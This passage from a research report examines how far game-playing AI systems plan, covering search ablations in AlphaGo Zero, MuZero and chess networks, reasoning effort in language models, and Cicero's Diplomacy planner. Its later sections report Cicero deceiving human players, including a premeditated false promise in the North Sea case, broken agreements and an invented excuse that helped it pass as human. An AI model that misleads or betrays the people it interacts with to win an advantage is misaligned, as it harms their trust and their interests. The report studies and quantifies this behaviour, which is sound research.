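| 8 | 0.66 | 0.71 | B | 0.5 |

The program plays B, the move it explored most often, by five simulations to three. Without search, it would follow its policy and play A. Deeper in the tree, it applies the same rule for whichever player is to move, so on the opponent's turns it concentrates on replies that are good for the opponent.

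### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported the best-known search ablation in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, 2017). They entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with earlier Go programs, giving each five seconds per move. They also entered its network without search, which played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The full system reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone reached 3,055.

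Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. No match could confirm this figure, and the ratings depend on results against programs of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The network played so well partly because it had learned from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself and searched before every move. The network then learned to predict the search's move probabilities, π, and the winner of the game, *z*. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, training minimised

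(*z* − *v*)² − Σ*ₐ* π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *v* is the network's value estimate and *p* is its policy. In the example above, the search explored A three times and B five times, so π would be 37.5% for A and 62.5% for B. Training would push the policy from 60–40 towards those figures. After enough of it, the network would play B without any search. Switching search off at the end therefore removes it from play, but leaves what the network has already learned from it.

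How much search adds also depends on how much of it the program does. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports 1,658 Elo for a chess program's policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000, added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate the program's original one reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, so even ten times as much search did not bring it up to the roughly 3,114 that the original reached with 10,000.

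### MuZero

MuZero uses tree search without being given the rules of the game. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own policy some steps ahead, and searches in that model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of this search: producing the targets the network learns from, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test.

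They trained several variants on eight tasks. On their scale, 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero, which uses search for all three purposes. None of the variants in the table searched during the final test.

| Task | Search for learning targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
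| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version with varying mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A fifth variant, which looked only one step ahead to produce its targets and otherwise followed its policy, had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. Search in the final test made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go.

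The percentages make some of the losses look smaller than they are. In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of puzzles and the version without search at test time solved 85%. The version without search kept 88% of the score but failed five times as often. In Go, MuZero's win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%, a loss of about 230 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero lost far more, but the two results are hard to compare because AlphaGo Zero played on the full 19×19 board, and MuZero ran only 150 simulations per move and played a single opponent.

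When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps during training, the policies remained reasonably strong even in Sokoban and Go. This is surprising for Sokoban, where a mistake may become obvious only many moves later. The value function may have learned to recognise bad positions, so the search did not have to follow them to the end.

Search also failed without a good policy to guide it. The researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and examines moves in an arbitrary order. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. They suggest that the value function misjudged positions that the policy would rarely have reached. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) similarly found that, without guidance from the policy, search in the learned model failed completely in the lunar-landing task and the Atari game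 Breakout. The effects of search and the network are therefore not simply additive, since a search that helps one network may be useless, or even harmful, with another.

Planning is often thought to help systems handle unfamiliar situations, so the team also tested Minipacman agents on new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that, scores fell sharply as the model's errors accumulated. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but those agents still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

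### Interpreting the size of a drop

A search ablation can show how much a particular program gains from search, with a given network, number of simulations and set of opponents. It is much better evidence of this than a win rate, because the network is the same in both conditions. But search also gives the program more computation. In one set of timings, AlphaZero took 4.5 milliseconds per move with its policy alone and 293 milliseconds with 400 simulations. The ablation doesn't show whether using the extra time to run a larger network could have helped as much.

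A drop may be small because training absorbed the results of planning into the network, because the task never required much planning, or because the score is too close to its maximum to show a difference. Comparing the final policy with one trained with almost no search helps distinguish these explanations. For MuZero, the medians of 90.3 and 46.7 suggest that the policy had absorbed a good deal from planning. But Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning.

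A large drop in playing strength when search is removed shows that a program depends on search, but not that it has long-range aims. AlphaGo Zero's search covers only moves on a Go board, up to the end of the game. Its drop of 2,130 Elo points is therefore strong evidence of what Carlsmith calls agentic planning within Go, but no evidence of strategic awareness.

The method also requires a search or planning component that can be removed. Cicero has a planning module, so its developers could run ablations on it. Gato has no such module, so an unchanged score would not show whether it plans.

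### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* is the clearest attempt to put the results of search into a network. The Google DeepMind team trained a chess transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations and compared it in one tournament with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

| Program | Policy alone | Value function alone | With 400 simulations |
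|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer scored 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Leela's value function alone came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so one cannot infer from playing strength whether a program searches. The value-function players still looked one move ahead, even though they are described as playing "without search", because they tried every legal move and chose the one that led to the best-looking position.

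The team interprets the transformer as evidence that networks can approximate general algorithms and are more than "mere" pattern recognisers. A sceptic can reply that the network has learned what good positions look like, and that it could evaluate a position well without working out what happens next. Both sides can accept that Stockfish did the planning for the training data, but they disagree about what the network does with a new position.

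Some results support the team's view. The transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), although fewer than 2% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen. The team suggests that successive layers might carry out successive steps of a calculation. However, extra layers can help with many kinds of processing, and the network with four layers did worse than the one with two.

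Other results look less like planning. In winning positions the transformer sometimes played aimlessly, because it rated several moves as almost certain wins and had no memory of which win it had been pursuing. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters passed over a forced mate in three moves for one in five. To prevent this, the team used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the five best moves all had a predicted win rate above 99%, so the published ratings depend slightly on search. The aimless play is only weak evidence against internal planning, because the training data gave every forced mate the same value, whether it took three moves or five.

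The transformer's Lichess rating was also much lower against other programs (2299) than against people (2895). People often resign lost positions, so the transformer doesn't have to finish those games, and programs may be better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable either.

Chess960 is a harder test because it shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes familiar openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the transformer plays at a rating of 2750 in standard chess but close to amateur level in Chess960. A player who calculates consequences should cope better, since the pieces still move in the same way. But search might not have prevented the drop, because a searching program also relies on evaluations that may be wrong in unfamiliar positions. A fairer comparison would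 add search to the same network and measure how much of the drop remained.

A network's training targets also affect what it learns. With equal amounts of data, networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations were about 250 Elo points stronger than one trained only on its chosen moves. The team thinks this is largely because the network trained on moves never saw how bad the alternatives were. Gato learned from actions alone, mostly from successful episodes, so it had little chance to learn how alternative actions compare.

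On this evidence, the transformer reproduces many of the results of planning in ordinary chess positions, which may be enough to meet Carlsmith's permissive definition in those positions. The most direct evidence of how a network produces such results is in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, where Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found representations of future moves in Leela that affect its choice of move in some positions.

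### Adding search to language models

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) did the opposite in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, adding search to a language model. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. It learned to keep track of the board, list legal moves and estimate their value. In one version, ordinary code ran a tree search, and the model supplied all the information about the game. This version reached grandmaster level in chess while searching roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero.

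In the other version, the model wrote out a search tree as text and then chose a move, with no outside program. The prompt set how many moves ahead to look and how many alternatives to consider, and the model played steadily better as this search budget grew. Schultz and colleagues showed that search can improve a language model's play even when the model does all of the searching in its own output. However, their model had been trained on search trees built with game engines, so the result does not show that general-purpose models search this way when they reason.

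Developers can also distill the results of search into a language model over several rounds of training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes one such model, QUEEN, whose estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, despite a 105-point drop in the fifth. Its final rating was more than 450 points above those of the general-purpose models tested, all of which used high reasoning effort. Each model played only 32 games, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

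### Reasoning length as an ablation

Most commercial language models have no separate search module. The closest equivalent to removing search is making the model reason less before it answers, which many developers allow through an "effort" setting. The comparison has to use the same model at different settings, because models differ in much more than how long they reason. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports Game Arena chess ratings of about 1315 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, though Gemini used around four times as many tokens per turn. Grok 4.20 used slightly more tokens than Gemini and was rated 663.

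*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison by having two small OpenAI models play noughts and crosses at three levels of effort against a perfect opponent.

| Effort | GPT-5 nano: optimal moves | Tokens per move | GPT-5 mini: optimal moves | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.1% | 1,055 | 75.8% | 351 |
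| Medium | 84.3% | 3,527 | 88.7% | 763 |
| High | 88.0% | 7,248 | 92.2% | 1,899 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each gained about 15 percentage points from low to high effort. Most of the gain came between low and medium, so additional effort helped less and less, as with tree search. Mini at medium effort played about as well as nano at high effort while using roughly a tenth of the tokens, so token count is a poor measure of useful planning.

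The effort setting may not change how long a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested reasoning models on tasks other than games and found that effort made almost no difference to the length of their answers to arithmetic problems. It interprets the setting mainly as an upper limit. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the model reasoned as much as before, so studies that vary the setting also need to report the tokens used.

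A model that reasons for longer may not look further ahead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied four-in-a-row, a game on a 4×9 board in which players can place a piece on any empty square. They used GPT-5 to turn the reasoning of 14 models into search trees, recording each move the model considered and the replies it anticipated. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at both medium and high effort, and it produced larger trees and won more often at high effort.

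However, models that considered more candidate moves tended to be more successful. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. The models looked an average of 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the lookahead they wrote down. They scored positions in each tree with a simple formula and predicted the model's move in two ways. The "full-tree" method scored the final position of each line and worked backwards, assuming best play by both sides. The "myopic" method scored only the positions one move ahead. The myopic method predicted every model's moves better. On turns where only one method was right, the myopic method was right 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times.

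A model might judge distant positions by something the formula left out, although the result held when the researchers changed the formula's features. They also deleted selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning and found that the choice of move depended mostly on the paragraphs about immediate options. A written plan that runs several moves ahead is therefore weak evidence that the plan determined the move. The study required access to models' full reasoning, which excluded proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers release only summaries.

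## Cicero: ablations and games against people

Researchers can test Cicero's parts by removing the planner, blocking the language model's messages or disconnecting the two. Meta's developers ran such tests with expert raters and in simulated games. Another team later recruited people to play against Cicero, and the players knew that bots were in the game. The results show that Cicero's success depends heavily on its planner, but there is much weaker evidence that its messages help it win.

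### Predicting and planning moves

Each turn, a network trained on human games uses the board, the recent orders and the conversation so far to estimate how likely each player is to give each possible set of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much a false claim could change this imitation policy's predictions in one position, with Cicero as England. The network initially gave a 94% probability to an English army crossing to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the network gave an 85% probability to Belgium.

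Cicero's planner revises these predictions with an algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do in that position and after that conversation. It looks for the policy π that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here *u*(π) is the player's expected score if the others act as predicted, and τ is the imitation policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

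*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ*ₐ* π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)),

which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score after action *a*.

Suppose the imitation policy gives France an 80% chance of moving its army out of Paris and a 20% chance of staying. France can expect 10% of the final score if it leaves and 16% if it stays.

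| λ | Predicted probability that France stays |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

The planner models France as doing roughly what the imitation policy predicts when λ is large, and as following its own interest when λ is small.

How closely a given opponent sticks to human habits is unknown, so Cicero uses six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3. In each of 256 rounds of calculation, it draws from these values and adjusts the players' policies to one another. It multiplies λ by ten in the first turn, because people play a wide variety of openings.

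Private conversations make opponents' orders harder to predict. If Cicero and Germany agree to attack England, Cicero must not assume that England knows. It therefore predicts each opponent's orders separately, using its conversation with that opponent. It then samples 1,000 combinations of orders for all its opponents and gives more weight to those in which the players coordinate as they typically do.

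For its own orders, Cicero chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

with λ set to only 0.003. In the Paris example, leaving is four times as likely as staying under the imitation policy. That advantage is worth 0.003 × log 4 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points of the final score, while staying gains six points, so Cicero would stay. The conversation strongly affects what Cicero expects others to do, but it decides Cicero's own move only when the alternatives are nearly equal.

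Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero's planner responds to different replies after Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and it withdraws its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. If England accepts but also asks Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would make it too vulnerable.

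### Turning a plan into a message

For the recipient's part of an intent, Cicero considers orders that the recipient seems reasonably likely to give and that a person might plausibly discuss at that point, and picks the ones that would benefit Cicero most. The intent also covers the next turn, but to save time an imitation network supplies that part without planning. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

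The developers had to teach the language model to follow intents, but the recorded human messages had no intent labels. A player's final orders were unreliable labels because the player might have lied or changed plans after writing. The developers therefore trained another network to infer which orders a message implied, leaving out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. To check it, they labelled 194 messages by hand. The inferred orders contained the labelled ones in 97% of cases, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The language model then learned to reproduce each human message from the board, the conversation and the inferred intent.

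Sixteen of Cicero's filters are classifiers that detect nonsense, and they rejected 53% of candidate messages in the league games. Another filter rejects messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. The developers tested it on 1,013 messages, of which 20 contradicted Cicero's intent. It caught 65% of the contradictions but also removed 24% of the other messages, so only about 13 of the roughly 250 messages it rejected were real contradictions.

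### Experts rate the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues tested what the intents contribute by comparing three versions of the language model in 126 situations from human games. The simplest version received only the conversation, the second also received the state of the game, and the full version received the intents as well. Two Diplomacy experts rated the unfiltered messages.

| Version | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
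|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

The simplest version never saw the plan, yet 76% of its messages were consistent with it, presumably because many messages in Diplomacy are compatible with almost any plan. The differences between versions are clearer in the number of inconsistent messages, which fell from 30 to 21 with the game state and to 9 with the intents. Intents therefore make Cicero's messages match its plans more reliably.

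The evidence on quality is weaker. Adding intents raised the number of high-quality messages from 37 to 47 out of 126, a difference that could be due to chance. "High quality" meant notably better than what an average human would write, and even the full model met this standard only about a third of the time. The two experts also co-authored the study. They did not know which version had written each message, but they had chosen the situations for being interesting, so the ratings provide little evidence of how the versions compare in routine exchanges.

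A separate test covered the filter that estimates the value of a message. For each of eight candidate messages, the planner predicts how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculates Cicero's expected score if it carries out its planned orders. If the expected scores of the best and worst candidates differ enough, the filter drops the bottom three and chooses at random among the rest. The developers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

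Experts compared messages the filter kept with messages it dropped in 127 scenarios. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The filter evidently removes some bad messages, but the experts judged only the text and did not see how anyone responded to it. The filter is also designed to prevent blunders, such as telling an enemy where the attack will come, rather than to find the most persuasive message.

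### Games among programs

The developers also tested different versions of Cicero by having one version at a time play against six copies of either the full Cicero or an imitation agent, which mimics human orders and messages without planning. They ran 280 games for each pairing. Seven equal players would each average 14.3% of the score.

| Version | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
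|---|---|---|
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores others' | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent, with no planning | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning greatly improves Cicero's play. A player that only imitated people scored 4.5% against six Ciceros, less than a third of an equal share. Replacing the value function learned through self-play with one learned from human games lowered the score by six points against either group. These results come closest to the search ablations on AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, and they support the view that Cicero's orders depend on its planner.

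The results for dialogue are harder to interpret. Against imitation agents, sending more messages greatly raised Cicero's score, while removing the intents did not lower it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, many friendly messages usually accompany friendly behaviour. The imitation agents had learned this pattern, so Cicero could mislead and exploit them just by writing often. The researchers warn that such games may be an unreliable test of dialogue. The scores did not reflect the clear benefit that the experts had seen from intents.

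Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran another 180 games among copies of Cicero to isolate the content of the messages. In each game, three randomly chosen players could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The messages took one of three forms, with 60 games for each:

- **Full language.** Cicero wrote its usual messages.
- **Moves only.** Cicero could send only messages about actions in the game.
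- **Random messages.** The software sent messages from old human games, matched for the year and for the countries of sender and recipient.

The researchers then estimated how message type and country affected the number of supply centres a player gained. The best message condition, moves only, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Playing France rather than Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (interval 2.0 to 3.6). A good starting position therefore helped far more than meaningful messages did.

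The baseline in this study was random talk rather than silence, which may explain why the effect looks smaller than in the developers' games, where a Cicero that neither sent nor read messages dropped from 14.3% to 10.5%. Sixty games per condition were also too few to rule out a gain of nearly one centre, which would be useful when an average share is about five.

Games among copies of Cicero cannot show how messages affect people, because every copy interprets messages with the same networks and gives them the same limited weight when choosing its orders. A human opponent may be flattered, offended or bored, and may remember a betrayal for the rest of the game.

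### The 2022 league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Cicero's opponents did not know that an AI was in their game. The developers feared that people who knew would try to identify the bot and treat it differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to find the bot to attack it. After the experiment, the developers told the players about the AI and asked for their consent to publish their conversations.

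Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the other six players split the remaining 74.2% of the points. The more useful comparison is with the 14.3% that an average player would get, and Cicero scored nearly twice that.

Among people who played more than one game, only three had a higher average than Cicero. One person with 11 games averaged 35.1%, well above Cicero, so the results show strong but not superhuman play. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player wrote during a game that they thought they were playing with an AI, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

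Short turns may have helped Cicero. People had five minutes per turn to negotiate with up to six others, while Cicero ran a separate machine for each conversation. The developers acknowledge that longer negotiations would be harder for Cicero, because people would discuss plans in more detail. They also think time pressure may have kept players from noticing some of Cicero's errors.

The league included no ablated version of Cicero, such as one that played without sending messages or without intents, so the scores don't show how much the messages contributed. The closest substitute is a count of coordinated moves, in which one player supports another player's unit and that unit makes the supported move. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these per game, and the human players averaged 3.5. The orders Cicero was planning at the start of each turn, before any messages, would have produced 2.1. A Meta program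 built for Diplomacy without messages would have produced 1.6.

Talking evidently helped Cicero fit its moves to those of its partners, though even with dialogue it coordinated less than people did. The comparison changes Cicero's orders and keeps everyone else's the same, so the benefit may have come mainly from Cicero learning what its partners were planning. The comparison cannot show how often Cicero changed anyone's mind.

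### Games with informed players

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested persuasion directly in 24 games. Each game had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The people knew they would be playing with a bot, and they had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

Cicero won 20 of the games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. In that case, they would win 20 or more by luck in about one of every hundred such series. Cicero also averaged more centres at the end than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria, although some of these averages come from very few human players. Cicero was clearly the stronger player, but "nearly always wins" overstates its advantage.

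To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before each round of negotiation. They asked people to enter theirs and logged Cicero's from its planner. A program then translated the messages into a formal notation and extracted the moves that players promised or suggested.

Suppose player *i* suggests that player *j* make move *a*. The suggestion counts as successful persuasion if

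*a* ∉ *I_j* and *a* ∈ *F_j*,

where *I_j* is the plan that *j* recorded before the conversation and *F_j* is the set of orders *j* finally gave. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea, and England talks it into going to Sweden instead, England has persuaded Germany. A broken commitment is simpler. Player *i* promises move *a*, but *a* ∉ *F_i*.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
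|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. When the recipient was human, people's attempts succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. This is the strongest available evidence that Cicero does not win by being unusually persuasive.

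Cicero's lower success rate at persuasion does not prove that its messages were worse, because the players knew about the bots and may have been less willing to follow their suggestions. Cicero's choice of proposals may also have lowered the rate, since it suggests moves that it already predicts the recipient is likely to make, and a move the recipient had already planned cannot count as persuasion.

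Players also guessed which opponents were bots. Their F-score, an accuracy measure that equals 1 when there are no errors, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know to look for it. But roughly two-thirds of each player's opponents were bots, so if the score measures how well players found the bots, labelling every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8. This makes the improvement over the game more convincing than the final score.

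The broken-commitment detector is crude. To test it, the researchers had an expert label about 4,800 messages. It flagged 39 of them, but only 20 were real broken commitments, a precision of 0.51. It missed another eight, so its recall was 0.71. Detection of persuasion was better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

A precision of 0.51 means that about half the flagged cases are false alarms, but this doesn't necessarily make Cicero look more honest than it was. If the detector makes errors at the same rate for every sender, correcting for them widens the gap, giving rates of about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. However, these estimates are based on only 28 real cases, and the detector may be more or less accurate on Cicero's writing than on human writing.

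The measure also misses whole kinds of deception. It compares particular moves with particular orders, so it cannot detect a false offer of alliance. It looks back only one message, while people often settle their plans over a long exchange. It also wrongly counts as deceptive a player who honestly changes plans and fails to tell a partner.

The players' own judgements suggest the opposite. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as deliberate lies, and the recipients caught five.

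Suspicion of bots probably explains part of the difference, and Cicero's contradictions may also contribute. In one test game, it suggested that Italy move to Venice, then said it disliked the idea. Another player could easily mistake such an error for a lie.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5%, compared with 2% of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

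A more informative experiment would keep the planner fixed and vary the messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a version of this, with Cicero restricted to messages about moves, but they planned only five to ten games, which would be enough to detect only a very large drop from 20 wins in 24.

### How far ahead Cicero plans

Cicero's planner simulates only the current turn, whereas a chess program searches several turns ahead. It then uses a value function to estimate the final score from the resulting position. The value function was trained on many complete games of self-play, so its estimates can reflect that a small loss now leads to a better position later. Cicero's moves can therefore serve long-term aims even though the explicit calculation covers a single turn.

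Cicero's developers acknowledge that it reasons about dialogue only within the current turn. This is because its value function receives the board and recent orders but none of the messages. If two positions have the same board and recent orders, it gives them the same value, even if an ally has just promised lasting friendship in one and threatened revenge in the other.

Meta's announcement went further and described Cicero as able to deduce that it will need a certain player's support later in the game, and then to work out a strategy for winning that player's favour. But the planner sets only the current turn's orders in an intent, and a network that imitates people fills in what comes next. Cicero's messages about later turns are therefore poor evidence that it has planned that far ahead, even when, as in one test game, it discusses with Italy whether to attack Turkey over the coming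 year.

The announcement also said that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. The informed players did not report this preference. In a survey with 42 responses, about half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and just under a third said the same of other players. The informed players are not directly comparable with the league players, because the league players did not know which opponent was the bot.

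This evidence supports part of the reasoning behind Cicero's "Medium" rating. Cicero's success depends on planning, but its negotiation is less strategic than its results suggest.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues reported controlling Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further, saying that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. After examining transcripts of its games, Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023).

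Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than the truth. The definition applies to a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, and it does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this was premeditated, because Cicero planned the attack before making the promise.

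In other cases, Cicero abandoned agreements it had made. It agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

Such betrayals can happen even if each message is sincere when Cicero sends it, because Cicero describes its current plan but revises that plan after every new message, and little in its design holds it to what it said. Suppose the imitation policy gives a 95% probability to keeping a promise and 1% to a particular way of breaking it. The penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × log 95 ≈ 0.014, so Cicero will break the promise if it expects to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points of the final score. Promises about later turns are even weaker, because the planner did not produce them.

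The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of mind. In the league, separate machines handled the conversations, and none restarted its work when a message arrived from a different player, so Cicero could contradict itself for a short time. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't seem enough to explain why the false promise and the attack fit together so well.

Alternatively, the language model may have reproduced a trick common in human games. The developers excluded suspected lies when they trained the network that infers intents, but not when they trained the language model. The filter that scores messages may also have favoured a reassuring message, since it rejects those that would lead the recipient to act against Cicero's interests. This filter is the only part of Cicero that evaluates how a message will affect the recipient's actions, and it could select a misleading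 message without any part of the program representing that message as false.

The false excuse that Park and colleagues cite is weaker evidence of strategy. Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure, and when a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. This may have helped it pass as human. But the language model was known to invent details about personal life, because people chat about such things during games, and the developers had tried to block these details with a list of about 100 words and phrases. The planner works only with orders on the board, so it cannot plan a story about a girlfriend.

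Park and colleagues show that Cicero deceived people, but they selected striking examples and did not estimate how often it did so. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the charge of premeditated deception, but it relies on Park and colleagues' example of England and Germany and so adds no independent evidence.

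"Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero says about its moves in the current turn, at least compared with human players. It fits Cicero's promises about later turns much less well, and the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab is hard to reconcile with the North Sea messages. Park and colleagues' "expert liar" is also too strong, because it implies a skill at deceiving people that nobody has measured. Cicero's betrayals are better evidence of agency than its false statements are, because they show the planner abandoning an agreement when another move has a higher expected score.

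Cicero predicts what a player will do from what the player has said and what would benefit that player. It does not separately judge whether the messages it receives are honest. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

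## Measures of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tests for agency by prediction: people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He calls this the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the system's construction and the laws of physics. For example, when Cicero's planner breaks an agreement because another move has a higher expected score, anyone who assumes that Cicero aims to score points could have predicted the betrayal.

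Several groups have turned Dennett's idea into formulas for goal-directedness, the extent to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour. Goal-directedness is one of the dimensions in Dung's agency profile. Unlike a rater's grade, a formula always gives the same number for the same inputs, but someone still has to choose those inputs.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behavior. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent picks actions that serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, even without search,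 is much easier to describe by the goal of winning at Go than by listing its weights. A system can therefore be strongly goal-directed in this sense without planning.

Let *M_A* be the average probability that a family of possible agents gives to the observed actions, and *M_D* the average that a family of devices gives them. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M_A* / (*M_A* + *M_D*).

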